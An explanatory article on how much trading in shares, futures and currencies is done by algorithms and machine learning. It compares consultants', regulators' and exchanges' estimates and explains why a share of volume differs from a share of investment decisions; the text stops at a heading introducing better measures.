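# How much financial trading is done by algorithms and machine learning

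## How a trade is decided and carried out

In algorithmic trading, software sets some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, without a person entering it. Banks, fund managers and specialist trading firms use such software to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies, cryptocurrencies and futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed today. Some of the software follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, and some relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past data. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, calls professional trading without computer algorithms an exception. But a trade involves several decisions, usually made by several people and firms, and software may make only some of them.

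Suppose a pension fund wants to buy $50 million of one company's shares, which at $50 each is a million shares. The fund can't trade directly on a stock exchange, so it gives the order to a broker, a firm that trades on behalf of clients for a fee. The broker can send the order to one of several exchanges, which are public markets with published prices, or look for a seller elsewhere.

### The order book and the firms around it

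For each share, an exchange keeps a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. BIS's *Electronic trading in fixed income markets* (2016), a study of bond trading by a group of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual form, the central limit order book: a queue of bids and offers that trade in a set order of priority. The best price comes first and, at the same price, usually the earliest order. A book for the fund's share might look like this (the numbers are invented):

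| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $50.03 | | 9,000 |
| $50.02 | | 8,000 |
| $50.01 | | 5,000 |
| $50.00 | | 3,000 |
| $49.99 | 4,000 | |
| $49.98 | 6,000 | |
| $49.97 | 7,000 | |

Every line consists of limit orders, which are instructions to trade at a stated price or better. A buyer with a limit of $49.99 never pays more than that, but may wait all day and get nothing. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best price available. It normally goes through, but the buyer learns the price only afterwards. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for private investors from the SEC, the American markets regulator, gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares in which the first 500 cost $3.00 each and the other 500 cost more.

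On the book above, a market order for 10,000 shares would take 3,000 at $50.00, 5,000 at $50.01 and 2,000 at $50.02, for an average of just under $50.01. The extra cost is small, but the pension fund wants a million shares. All the visible offers together come to 25,000 shares, or 2.5% of what it needs. A market order for the full million would use them up and then keep buying from any offers at higher prices. Traders call this market impact, the price movement that a trader's own buying or selling causes.

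Many of the orders in such a book come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker that buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.00 keeps a cent a share. It loses money when it sells to someone who still has far more to buy, because the price then rises before it can replace the shares. Market makers therefore watch for large buyers and raise their prices when they suspect one. If the fund placed a single limit order for a million shares at $49.99, everyone watching the book would see it.

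The broker can also trade off-exchange, for example in a dark pool, a private electronic venue that does not display its orders. There the fund may find another institution that wants to sell just as quietly. Or a dealer, often a large bank, may sell the fund the whole amount from its own account at a single price. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) compares buying from a dealer with buying gradually in the currency (FX) market, and the comparison also applies to a large block of shares. A client that accepts a dealer's quote knows its cost at once, but pays a wider spread between buying and selling prices because the dealer takes over the risk that the market moves. A client that buys gradually carries that risk until its last purchase and learns its average price only then.

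### Five decisions

The fund's purchase breaks down into five decisions.

1. How much capital to commit, and to what goal. The fund's trustees decide to keep, say, 40% of its money in shares so that it can pay pensions for decades.
2. What to buy or sell. A portfolio manager picks this company.
3. How large a position to hold. The manager settles on $50 million.
4. When, where and at what price to trade. The fund's trader and the broker spread the purchase over several days and venues.
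5. What limits apply, and who can stop the trade. The trustees cap the holding in any one company, and risk staff at the fund and at the broker set ceilings on orders and can halt them.

A system's trading authority is the set of these decisions that it can make and carry out without a person's approval.

Decisions 3 and 4 both involve a quantity, so they are easy to confuse. Traders call the full $50 million order the parent order and the smaller orders sent to the market child orders. Suppose the broker's software sends 1,000 child orders of 1,000 shares each, about one every two minutes over five days of US trading. The software may choose the size of each child order, but the manager chose the size of the parent. An execution algorithm is software like this, which buys or sells an amount someone else has chosen, usually in small pieces over time. It makes only the choices that fall within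 decision 4.

People often keep part of decision 4 as well. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*, staff guidance on what brokers must disclose about how they handle orders, lists the acts that count as a broker's use of discretion: picking particular venues, choosing among trading algorithms and adjusting an algorithm's settings. BIS found that clients in the currency market often choose the provider, type of algorithm, venues and urgency of trading themselves. Some clients also watch the execution and change the settings partway through. The software decides the individual child orders within the limits set by these choices.

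Several parties hold decision 5 at the same time, and they use their own software for much of it. ESMA expects trading firms to run pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. A "hard block" stops any order above a set price, value or volume, and a trader may not override it alone. A "soft block" warns the trader, who can dismiss it. People set the thresholds, and ESMA wants risk and compliance staff involved along with the traders in setting those for hard blocks. It also wants firms to check the running total of the child orders against the parent order. Each of the pension fund's child orders, for example, is worth about $50,000 and would pass a limit of $100,000 per order, so that limit alone would not stop a faulty program stuck in a loop, which could send 1,600 of them and spend $80 million.

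### Rules, learned models, adaptive models and LLM agents

Software can decide on trades in quite different ways. The oldest is to follow a rule written by a person, such as "buy 1,000 shares every two minutes". Private investors use such rules too. In an SEC example of a trailing stop order, an investor who bought at $20 tells the broker to sell if the price falls $1 below its highest point. When the price rises to $24, the trigger rises to $23, and the order to sell is sent if the price falls to $23. Anyone who reads the rule can tell in advance what will trigger the sale, but not the exact sale price.

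A learned model gets its trading rule from data through machine learning. A fund manager might assemble twenty years of company accounts and share prices and have a computer adjust thousands of numerical weights until the model's forecasts match the returns that followed. The finished model ranks 3,000 companies, and the manager buys from the top of the list. People choose the data and what the model should predict, but nobody writes the formula that ranks the companies. The model then stays the same until someone replaces it.

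An adaptive model is a learned model that its operators refit, or that updates itself, as new data arrive. A broker might use one to predict how far the next child order will push the price, and refit it every night on the day's trades. Given the same order book, the model could then produce a different order on Friday than on Monday. This creates a problem for decision 5, because whoever approved Monday's version has not seen Friday's. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changes such as retraining its machine-learning components, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

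The industry also uses "adaptive" more loosely. BIS applies it to execution algorithms that respond to market conditions in real time, as the more sophisticated ones in the currency market do. A program can respond to the market without learning from it, as a trailing stop does when it follows a fixed rule to move with every new high.

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can plan and use tools, including tools that place orders. A manager might tell it to put $50 million into a well-run European utility. The agent would read company reports and news, choose a company, and submit the order through the broker's software. The manager's instruction is in ordinary language and leaves open much that a hand-written rule would have to specify. Without the order tool, the model could only recommend a trade, and the manager would decide whether to make it.

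A program's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much authority it has. A crude rule can control a large account by itself, while a far more capable model drafts memos that a committee ignores.

### Electronic, algorithmic, high-frequency and AI trading

Press reports and surveys often use these four labels interchangeably. Electronic trading is the broadest of the first three. Under the definition BIS uses, it covers any trade in which an electronic system brings buyer and seller together, even if a person types every order. Algorithmic trading, which BIS calls automated trading, is a subset of electronic trading, and high-frequency trading (HFT) is a subset of algorithmic trading. In HFT, a firm trades very fast by algorithm on its own account and usually holds a position for seconds or minutes. HFT firms place their computers next to the exchange's to save time, and they often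 cancel more than 80% of their orders.

It is not always clear which trading counts as HFT. The legal definition, given in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, is based on fast connections, a high rate of messages and the absence of human intervention in individual orders. It doesn't include how long a firm holds its positions, so it may cover different trading from a definition based on holding times. BIS acknowledges that HFT is hard to identify in practice.

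AI trading, in the sense of trading in which a learned model or an LLM agent makes at least one of the five decisions, cuts across the other three:

| Trade | Electronic | Algorithmic | High-frequency | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trader accepts a dealer's quote on a screen | Yes | No | No | No |
| An execution algorithm buys 1,000 shares every two minutes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A fast market maker sets its quotes by a hand-written formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
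| A fast market maker sets its quotes with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A learned model picks a share, and a trader decides when and how much to buy and deals entirely by telephone | No | No | No | Yes |

Regulators' definitions follow the second column. Under the European rule, which the FCA's *algorithmic trading* entry reproduces, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, its price or its quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Software that only chooses the venue does not count. In the British text of the rules, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* sets out, intervention is limited if an automated system makes decisions at any one stage between initiating an order and executing it. ESMA adds in non-binding guidance that trading is still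 algorithmic if a trader must approve each order before it goes out, because the algorithm has set the order's parameters. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count unless the execution is algorithmic.

Under these definitions, all $50 million of the pension fund's purchase is algorithmic trading if an execution algorithm buys the shares, even if the manager picked the company after years of visiting its factories. None of it is if a trader decides whether, when and how much to buy and enters every order by hand, even if a learned model picked the company. The label depends on whether software set any of the order's parameters, which mostly happens in decision 4. A market where software makes decision 4 for most of the volume and people make the other four decisions could therefore have the same share of algorithmic trading as a market where software also chooses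 what to own and how much of it. How far software, and learned and adaptive models in particular, has moved into the other four decisions is an open question.

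## Estimates for equities, futures and currencies

No reliable worldwide figure exists for the share of trading done by algorithms, because nobody measures it the same way across all markets. The quality of the figures depends on each market's records. On the large American futures exchanges, traders mark each order as manual or automated, so the regulator can count them. Public data on American share trading contain no such mark, so the best-known figures are consultants' estimates. In the currency market, dealers tell central banks whether they made a trade electronically or by voice, but these reports don't show whether software made any of the decisions. Many of the figures still in circulation are old, some from 2009.

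### US shares and the "60 to 75 percent"

The common claim that algorithms do 60 to 75 percent of share trading in the United States goes back to estimates from 2009. Those estimates covered only high-frequency trading.

Mackenzie (2009), in the Financial Times article *High-frequency trading under scrutiny*, reported an estimate by the consultancy TABB Group that high-frequency trading (HFT) made up as much as 73% of daily US equity volume, up from 30% in 2005. The estimate came from a commentary that TABB partner Robert Iati published in July 2009. TABB soon lowered the figure to 70% in a follow-up report. According to *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*, a notice of that report in the trade publication Global Custodian, TABB's analysts acknowledged that unclear definitions and a lack of empirical evidence left the exact share open to debate, but they thought nobody disputed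 that HFT dominated the market.

TABB had no record of the HFT firms' trades because most of these firms kept their identities and strategies secret. *What Percentage of U.S. Equity Trades Are High Frequency Trades?* (2010), a blog post, reproduces an October 2009 explanation of the method by TABB's research director, Adam Sussman. Since 2006, TABB had collected trading volumes from 115 head traders at American institutional investors. It scaled these up to cover all institutions, estimated private investors' trading from retail and government data, and estimated electronic market makers' volume from exchange data. It also discussed the method with several HFT firms.

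With a method like this, a mistake about one group of traders can change the figure for another. In September 2010 TABB divided US volume into 56% for high-frequency traders (including market makers), 17% for institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds, 15% for hedge funds, 11% for private investors and 1% for others. If institutions and hedge funds had done 40% of the trading instead of 32%, and the estimates for private investors and others were right, the high-frequency share would have been 48%.

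Estimates also depend on the unit used. In autumn 2009 TABB had two figures for the same market, 70% of "trading volume" and 61% of "share volume". Sussman reminded readers of the 61% figure to count each share twice, once for its buyer and once for its seller. In an invented example of ten equal-sized trades, HFT firms are on both sides of four trades, on one side of another four, and absent from two. They account for 12 of the 20 sides, or 60%, but take part in eight of the ten trades, or 80%, and either figure could be reported as the high-frequency share of trading.

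Other research firms got quite different results for about the same period. *New World Order*, Lee's report for Aite Group, put high-frequency trading at more than 60% of average daily volume. Celent estimated 42% of share volume for the last quarter of 2009 and forecast that this would rise to 54% a year later. It based its estimate on assumptions about how many hedge funds, trading firms and market makers would adopt strategies that depend on speed. The blog post also quotes an analyst at Woodbine, who put high-frequency trading at about 40% and electronic trading of all kinds at up to 70%. These estimates of high-frequency trading in the same market at about the same time range from about 40% to 73%.

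Official documents then repeated the consultants' numbers. In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment, the SEC wrote that estimates of high-frequency volume varied widely but were typically 50% or higher. A footnote cites a Reuters article that gave 60% and a Wall Street Journal article that gave more than half. The SEC had not measured the volume itself, and it warned that the lack of a clear definition might explain some of the variation. The Chicago Fed newsletter *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (2010) gave an estimate of 70% for 2009. Later readers could easily have mistaken these figures for official statistics.

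The economic consultancy Brattle (2011) gave two figures in one newsletter: more than 70% of exchange volume and, from TABB, 56% of all US equity trades by value in 2010. TABB's figure for Europe that year was 38%.

People also confused the figures' sources and labels early on. Skinner (2010), a finance blogger, complained that Wikipedia credited the 73% to Aite Group, and reminded readers that high-frequency trading is only one kind of algorithmic trading. The algorithmic share in 2009 must therefore have been at least as large as the high-frequency share, and was probably larger. A rough calculation for about 2010 suggests the size of the gap. Mondo Visione, a financial news service, carried a TABB forecast that institutional investors would send 35% of their trading through algorithms in 2011. If 35% applied to the institutions and hedge funds in TABB's breakdown, they would have added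 about 11 percentage points to the 56% for high-frequency traders, for a total of about 67%. That total is within the commonly claimed range, but it is not a measurement, since it combines two consultants' estimates with an assumption.

High-frequency trading's share of US equity trading also fell after 2009. Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims* cites a later Aite Group estimate of 48% to 50%, down from 60% to 65% in 2009, when the field was less crowded and profits were easier to make. There is no official US figure for today's market, since the SEC does not regularly publish the share of equity volume that comes from algorithms or from high-frequency firms. The "60 to 75 percent" figure therefore describes, at best, the market as consultants saw it in 2009.

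### What institutional investors report

A more recent American figure is much lower. For *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 253 buy-side traders in North America between January and June 2025. These traders, who work for fund managers and other firms that trade in order to invest, sent nearly 40% of their flow through algorithms and expected the share to grow.

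The 40% figure is compatible with a market-wide share of 60% or 70% because it leaves out high-frequency firms, market makers and private investors. It covers how customers like the pension fund that wants a million shares hand over their orders. If the fund's trader telephones a broker instead of choosing an algorithm, the order isn't counted in the 40%, even though the broker's trader may still use an execution algorithm to fill it. Software could therefore handle well over 40% of institutional orders at some stage. The figure also comes from interviews with traders, and no one has checked it against order records.

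If TABB's forecast for 2011 was about right, the share has grown from 35% to nearly 40% in fourteen years. The comparison is loose because the two firms interviewed different people and may have asked different questions, but it doesn't suggest rapid growth. Some trading desks also automate the choice between algorithms. In the 2025 survey, 36% of desks used an "algo wheel", a program that distributes orders among brokers' algorithms by preset rules. That was four percentage points more than a year earlier.

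### India's exchange data

In India, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of share trades by value by the end of February 2025, according to *Trading with machine* (2025), a Business Standard editorial based on data from the National Stock Exchange (NSE). People had traded the larger part until the financial year 2023–24. Shares were the last segment where algorithms overtook people. In derivatives (contracts such as futures and options whose value depends on another price), algorithms had led for most of a decade. Most traders in Indian shares are still individuals, even though algorithms account for most of the value traded.

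Colocation accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover on the NSE in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to a forum summary of the exchange's monthly report, *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). Colocation means that a trading firm keeps its computer in the exchange's data centre, so this figure measures where orders come from. An algorithm that runs in a broker's office would count towards the 54% but not towards colocation.

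The other figure is for dealer-led trading, the older method in which an investor calls a dealer at a brokerage. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reported that dealer-led systems fell from more than 60% of share turnover in the financial year 2014–15 to about 25.1% in 2025–26. The remaining 75% cannot all be attributed to algorithms, because an investor who buys through a phone app bypasses the dealer without using an algorithm to set the order's price, size or timing.

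### Futures: traders mark their own orders

Data on automated trading are better for American futures than for American shares, because CME Group, the world's biggest exchange company, requires traders to mark each electronic order as manual or automated. An order counts as automated if software generates it or manages its submission. The category therefore includes orders from an algorithm carrying out a fund manager's purchase as well as those from a high-frequency market maker. Traders mark the orders themselves, so the accuracy of the totals depends on how accurately they do so.

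*Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) counts these marks in CME's transaction records. Haynes and Roberts are economists at the CFTC, the American futures regulator. They compared the two years from November 2016 to October 2018 with the two years before. In their results, "equities" means futures on share indices, not shares.

| Product group | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 | Manual, 2016–18 | Not electronic, 2016–18 |
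|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 3.0% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 6.8% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 3.2% |

These percentages are shares of the number of contracts traded, not their value. The last column covers trades in the old trading pits and privately negotiated block trades. Haynes and Roberts also give each group's share of the whole market. Adding up the automated parts gives about 70% of all CME volume in 2016–18, compared with about 65% in 2014–16. Interest-rate futures count most in that total because they made up almost half of all contracts.

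The automated share varied widely between products in the same group. Within agriculture, automated orders made up 55.2% of volume in grains and oilseeds, 25.5% in lumber and 22.9% in dairy. Within energy, the share was 70.4% for crude oil and zero for electricity, where all the volume was in non-electronic trades. The automated share grew fastest where it had been low, rising from 45.8% to 59.5% in livestock and by a similar amount in metals.

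The automated share fell in one of the products that Haynes and Roberts examined individually, the E-mini Nasdaq-100, even as its volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts. This is a futures contract on an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. In the equivalent contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, volume fell and the automated share rose. Automation and volume often rose together, as in silver and crude oil, but not in these two contracts.

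The automated share of trading can depend more on the type of trade than on the product. In the E-mini S&P 500, 77% of the volume in outright trades was automated, but only 32% in spread trades. An outright trade is the purchase or sale of a contract with a single expiry date. A spread trade combines two or more contracts, for example by selling the one that expires in March and buying the one that expires in June. Investors who want to keep a position beyond March have to make that switch, called rolling. When many of them roll at once, the manual share of trading rises, then falls again afterwards. A count in an expiry week would therefore show less automation than a count in an ordinary week, even if traders' technology had not changed.

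Haynes and Roberts also examined who traded with whom. Compared with the two previous years, volume with an automated trader on both sides grew in every product they followed individually except the E-mini Nasdaq-100. It rose 67% in live cattle and 65% in copper. Trades between two manual traders shrank most. Haynes and Roberts infer that manual traders were switching to software, or that firms already using software were trading more. Within the last two years of the data, however, the share of trading between two automated traders fell in crude oil and the E-mini S&P 500.

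The automated share rose among large accounts in most products and fell among smaller accounts in many. Haynes and Roberts define large accounts as those with at least 0.5% of a product's volume on a given day. Small traders may have gone back to manual trading, but the figures would look the same if small automated firms had grown enough to join the large group.

A separate CFTC report from March 2019 found higher automated shares for the same exchange because it counted transactions instead of contracts. According to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, livestock was the only one of the eight markets that the CFTC's market intelligence branch examined where the automated share of trades was below 70%. Grains and oilseeds were therefore at 70% or more, compared with the 55.2% that Haynes and Roberts found by counting contracts.

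A difference in trade size could explain much of the gap. If one person sells 60 contracts in a single trade and a program sells 40 contracts one at a time, the program accounts for 40% of the contracts but 40 of the 41 transactions, or 98%. The two CFTC studies also cover different periods, so trade size may not explain all of the gap. Contracts are the better measure of how much business algorithms handle, because a count of transactions gives a one-contract trade the same weight as a trade of 500.

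Both studies stop in 2018. Their numbers describe the market of that time and can't settle how far automation has gone since.

### Currencies: 59%, 10–20% and 70%

Three percentages circulate for the currency market, and each measures a different activity.

The 59% is the share of turnover that traders executed electronically in April 2025. It comes from a survey that central banks carry out every three years, and BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) analyses the results. The survey covers spot trades, in which the two sides exchange currencies almost at once, and derivatives such as forwards and swaps, in which they agree on an exchange at a later date. The rest was voice trading, which customers still use for large spot trades that might otherwise move the price and for derivatives with unusual terms. The electronic share had hardly changed since the previous survey, but April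 2025 was an unusual month because announcements of new US tariffs set off a burst of trading.

The 59% includes trades in which a person, such as a company treasurer, clicks on a bank's quote, so it is only an upper limit on the algorithmic share of the whole currency market that month. The true share is lower by an unknown amount.

The 2020 BIS study covered only execution algorithms, which it estimated handled 10–20% of global spot currency trading, or roughly $200 billion to $400 billion a day. Finextra's *FX execution algorithms contribute to market functioning but bring new challenges* reports that the study drew on a survey of 70 sophisticated market participants. The range is wide because there was little data. BIS described the use of execution algorithms as widespread but not dominant.

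BIS deliberately excluded market-making algorithms from this estimate, along with the "opportunistic" algorithms that hedge funds and trading firms use to seek their own profit. Both are also forms of algorithmic trading, so the 10–20% understates the algorithmic share of spot trading by an unknown amount, whereas the 59% is an overestimate.

The figure of about 70% refers to a single trading platform. BIS's *Monitoring of fast-paced electronic markets* (2018), a report by central bankers, says that algorithms submitted an estimated 70% of orders on EBS, based on data from EBS itself. Dealers use the platform's central order book to trade spot currencies with one another. An earlier BIS article measured volumes instead of orders. It put algorithmic trading at 28% of EBS volumes in 2007 and 68% in 2013, according to Finance Magnates' *Boundaries of Retail Forex Blurred as Multi-Bank Platforms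 Overtake Interdealer Market*.

Algorithms' share of orders can be very different from their share of trading, because many orders never trade. Suppose algorithms submit 70 of 100 equally large orders and people submit the other 30. If a fifth of the algorithms' orders and half of the people's orders trade, algorithms account for 14 executed orders and people for 15. Algorithms would then have placed 70% of the orders but done about 48% of the trading.

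EBS is also unrepresentative of the currency market, so the share of algorithms there can't be used to estimate their share of currency trading as a whole. In 2018, BIS noted that the proportion of trading on platforms like EBS had dwindled. By 2025, dealers matched more than 80% of their customers' trades internally, against other customers' orders or their own positions, so these trades never reached a public order book. The 84.4% for currency futures at CME can't be used for the whole market either, because those futures are a separate market with its own exchange.

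Suppose the treasurer buys $10 million worth of euros by clicking on her bank's quote. Her trade counts towards the 59% but not the 10–20%, because she didn't use an execution algorithm. If she had used one to buy the same amount in small pieces, it would have counted towards both. Her bank may have sold more euros than it wants to, and its market-making program may send an order to EBS to buy some back. That order counts towards the 70%, and if it trades, the trade also adds to electronic turnover.

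### Government bonds

There is less evidence for government bonds. BIS observed in the 2018 study that traders in US Treasuries, the American government's bonds, relied less on the telephone than before, but it gave no figure for the share of trading done by algorithms. The 71.2% for interest-rate futures at CME includes futures on Treasury notes, but it doesn't measure trading in the bonds themselves. Although futures prices closely follow bond prices, the bonds trade in a different market, largely through dealers.

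### The main figures

Only the first four rows of the table describe trading in 2025 or later. The others are historical.

| Market | Figure | Date | Unit | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, institutional investors | Nearly 40% | January–June 2025 | Investors' own order flow, from interviews | Orders that investors send through algorithms | Crisil Coalition Greenwich |
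| Indian shares (NSE) | About 54% | February 2025 | Value of trades | Algorithmic trading | Business Standard |
| Indian shares (NSE) | 43.4% | Financial year from April 2026, to date | Turnover | Orders from computers at the exchange | *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* |
| Currencies, all instruments | 59% | April 2025 | Turnover | Electronic trading, including clicks by people | BIS |
| US shares | 73%, later revised to 70% | 2009 | Trading volume | High-frequency trading | TABB, in Global Custodian |
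| US shares | 42% | Last quarter of 2009 | Number of shares | High-frequency trading | Celent |
| US and European shares | 56% and 38% | 2010 | Value of trades | High-frequency trading | TABB, in Brattle |
| CME futures, by product group | 55.5% (agriculture) to 84.4% (currencies) | November 2016–October 2018 | Contracts | Orders that traders marked as automated, including execution algorithms | Haynes and Roberts |
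| E-mini S&P 500 futures | 77% of outright trades, 32% of spread trades | November 2016–October 2018 | Contracts | Orders that traders marked as automated | Haynes and Roberts |
| Spot currencies | 10–20% | 2020 | Turnover | Execution algorithms only | BIS |
| Spot currencies on EBS | About 70% | Published 2018 | Orders | Algorithms of any kind | BIS |

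## Why a share of volume is not a share of decisions

Volume includes shares that a market maker buys and resells within seconds, and it doesn't distinguish between a manager deciding which company's shares to trade and a program deciding when to trade them. A hypothetical sale from one fund to another shows how much software's share of volume can differ from its share of decisions.

### A sale from Fund A to Fund B

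The manager of Fund A decides to sell $50 million of a company's shares, and a broker's execution algorithm sells them in small pieces. A high-frequency market maker buys every piece. The manager of Fund B decides to buy $50 million of the same shares, and Fund B's trader buys them from the market maker by clicking on its offers. For simplicity, this example assumes that the price doesn't move and the market maker earns nothing.

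| Seller | Buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A, by execution algorithm | Market maker, by algorithm | $50 million |
| Market maker, by algorithm | Fund B, by hand | $50 million |

The volume is $100 million, although only $50 million of shares has moved from one investor to another. Each trade has a buying side and a selling side, so the sides add up to $200 million. The usual statistics follow from these amounts:

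- Algorithms are on at least one side of 100% of the volume, because the market maker takes part in both trades.
- Algorithms account for 75% of the sides: Fund A's sale and the market maker's purchase and sale, or $150 million of $200 million.
- The high-frequency firm accounts for 50% of the sides, or $100 million of $200 million.
- Software chose 0% of the positions held overnight. At the close, Fund A owns $50 million less of the company, Fund B owns $50 million more, and the market maker owns none. The two managers chose both changes.

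If Fund A's algorithm had sold directly to Fund B, the volume would have been $50 million, and an algorithm would have been on one of the two sides. Adding the market maker doubled the volume and raised the algorithmic share of sides from 50% to 75%, but the funds would have ended the day with the same holdings without the market maker.

Now suppose that a learned model at Fund B picks the company and the amount, and the trader enters the orders exactly as the model specifies. The volume figures stay the same, but software has now chosen one of the two overnight changes. If a model had also chosen Fund A's sale, software would have chosen both changes, and algorithms would still account for 75% of the sides.

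The market maker's software makes real decisions in all these versions. It sets the prices at which it will trade and decides whether to trade at all. But these decisions are about shares the market maker intends to sell, usually within minutes.

### How the method of counting changes the result

The algorithmic share of a market can depend on whether one counts trades, contracts or value, as in the CFTC's studies of futures. It also depends on how one counts the two sides of each trade. In the E-mini S&P 500 future between November 2016 and October 2018, Haynes and Roberts found automated traders on both sides of 55.3% of the volume, on one side of 35.1% and on neither side of 8.9%. (The rest did not trade electronically.) One could correctly report that algorithms traded with each other in 55% of the volume, that they accounted for 73% of it when each side is counted separately, or that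 they took part in 90% of it.

Estimates of HFT vary even more, because researchers must also decide who counts as a high-frequency trader. They can count everything that specialist HFT firms trade, or they can count the trading of any firm that changes or cancels its orders fast enough.

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, ESMA economists Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) identified high-frequency trading (HFT) in two ways, by type of firm and by behaviour, using the same data. The data covered 100 shares from nine EU countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013, with about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages. To sort firms by type, they used company websites, newspaper articles, industry events and sometimes the advice of supervisors, and classed 20 of 394 groups of firms as HFT. To sort by behaviour, they measured how long each firm left its orders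 unchanged. If the fastest tenth of a firm's changes and cancellations in a share came within 100 milliseconds, they counted all its trading in that share as HFT.

| Unit | HFT by type of firm | HFT by lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks account for most of the difference between 24% and 43%. The first method leaves them out because they aren't specialist HFT firms, but trading by banks that passed the speed test came to 22% of all value traded. The speed test excluded some of the specialist firms' slower trading, worth 5% of the total.

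Newspapers and trade publications could choose from six numbers. *HFT Nearly Half Of Equity Value Trades In European Markets* (Russell-Kraft, 2014) reported a range of 24% to 43% and based its headline on the upper end. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* used the 76% figure. A headline that identified high-frequency trading by type of firm and measured it by value traded could have said "a quarter" for the same month.

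Bouveret and colleagues' lower bound of 24% and likely upper bound of 43% are not strict limits. The upper figure comes from a speed test with a cut-off of 100 milliseconds. The same test gives 37% of value traded with a cut-off of 50 milliseconds and 60% with 500. On the Italian exchange, the method behind the lower bound, which is based on type of firm, gave a higher figure than the speed test, 25% against 20%. On the Spanish exchange it gave no HFT at all, because no specialist firm was a direct member, while the speed test gave 32%.

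Other methods widened the range further. Firms that kept their computers at the exchange accounted for about 75% of value traded, but many of them were banks and brokers that also traded slowly for clients. A test based on how many messages a firm sent about a share gave 5% with a threshold of two messages a second and 48% with one every ten seconds. Another test compared a firm's orders with all orders on the same exchange. It gave 1% to 30%, depending on the threshold, and up to 78% if a firm that qualified in one share counted as high-frequency in every share it traded there.

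The 24% figure better measures how much specialist HFT firms trade. The 43% figure is closer to the share of trading that comes from firms that can react very fast, although it also includes slower trading that banks do for their customers. Neither figure can show how much of what investors own was chosen by software, because a bank's fast program may be carrying out a pension fund's order.

### Turnover and holdings

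Trading volume is the amount traded over a period, such as a day. A trader who owns few shares at any one moment can therefore produce a very large volume by buying and selling many times a day.

The market maker between the two funds could handle all the trading without ever holding more than $1 million of shares. It buys $1 million of shares from Fund A, sells them to Fund B and repeats this 50 times. It accounts for half of all trade sides, but a 2% price drop would lose it at most $20,000. Fund B accounts for a quarter of the sides but ends up holding $50 million of shares, so it loses $1 million if the price drops by 2% the next morning.

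Haynes and Roberts estimated how long large accounts held positions in American futures. For each account, they compared the day's purchases with its sales of the same contract. An account that bought 100 contracts and sold 90 had reversed 90 and ended the day with 10 more than before. They repeated the comparison for intervals of one, three and five minutes. They found that in many products, automated large traders typically closed a position in much less than a day, and often within a minute. Manual large traders held positions for much longer in most products.

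The table below restates their results for 2016–18 as percentages of each group's own volume. These percentages are approximate because the rescaling assumes, based on their numbers, that they measured both groups against the combined volume of all large accounts.

| Product | Automated, reversed within a minute | Automated, reversed within the day | Manual, reversed within a minute | Manual, reversed within the day |
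|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini S&P 500 | 70% | 97% | 19% | 52% |
| Crude oil | 59% | 95% | 13% | 65% |
| Eurodollar (a future on interest rates) | 21% | 88% | 3% | 37% |
| Corn | 32% | 84% | 9% | 61% |

An execution algorithm working for a pension fund normally only buys or only sells on a given day. Large automated accounts reversed 97% of their E-mini volume by the evening, so little of that volume can have come from such orders. These accounts made up 52.7% of all volume in the E-mini, one of the world's busiest futures contracts, so roughly half of its volume was automated trading that left the account with no new position overnight.

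Not every human trader is a long-term investor. In three of the four products, large manual accounts also reversed more than half their volume within the day. The comparison leaves out smaller accounts, which did about 43% of E-mini trading and may have behaved differently.

European data support the same conclusion. Specialist HFT firms accounted for about 28% of value traded during continuous trading but only 3% in auctions, in which an exchange collects orders and executes them together at a single price. Bouveret and colleagues suggest that these firms try to sell their holdings before the closing auction to avoid carrying them overnight.

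A few firms can generate a large share of trading volume. Bouveret and colleagues cite a 2012 study of the E-mini by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, in which 65 of 34,403 firms qualified as high-frequency traders and accounted for about 54.4% of daily volume. A firm qualified only if its typical overnight position was no more than 5% of the contracts it traded that day. Because the study selected firms for small overnight positions, it isn't evidence that high-frequency traders hold little overnight, but it does show how much volume such firms can generate.

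These firms matter despite their small holdings. Their quotes affect the prices that both funds get, and a fund may find it hard to sell if all these firms stop buying. But influencing prices over the next few minutes doesn't give them control over who owns the company next month.

### Better measures of authority

Four other quantities would reveal more about a system's trading authority than its share of volume does. Data exist for some of them, but mostly in records that aren't public.

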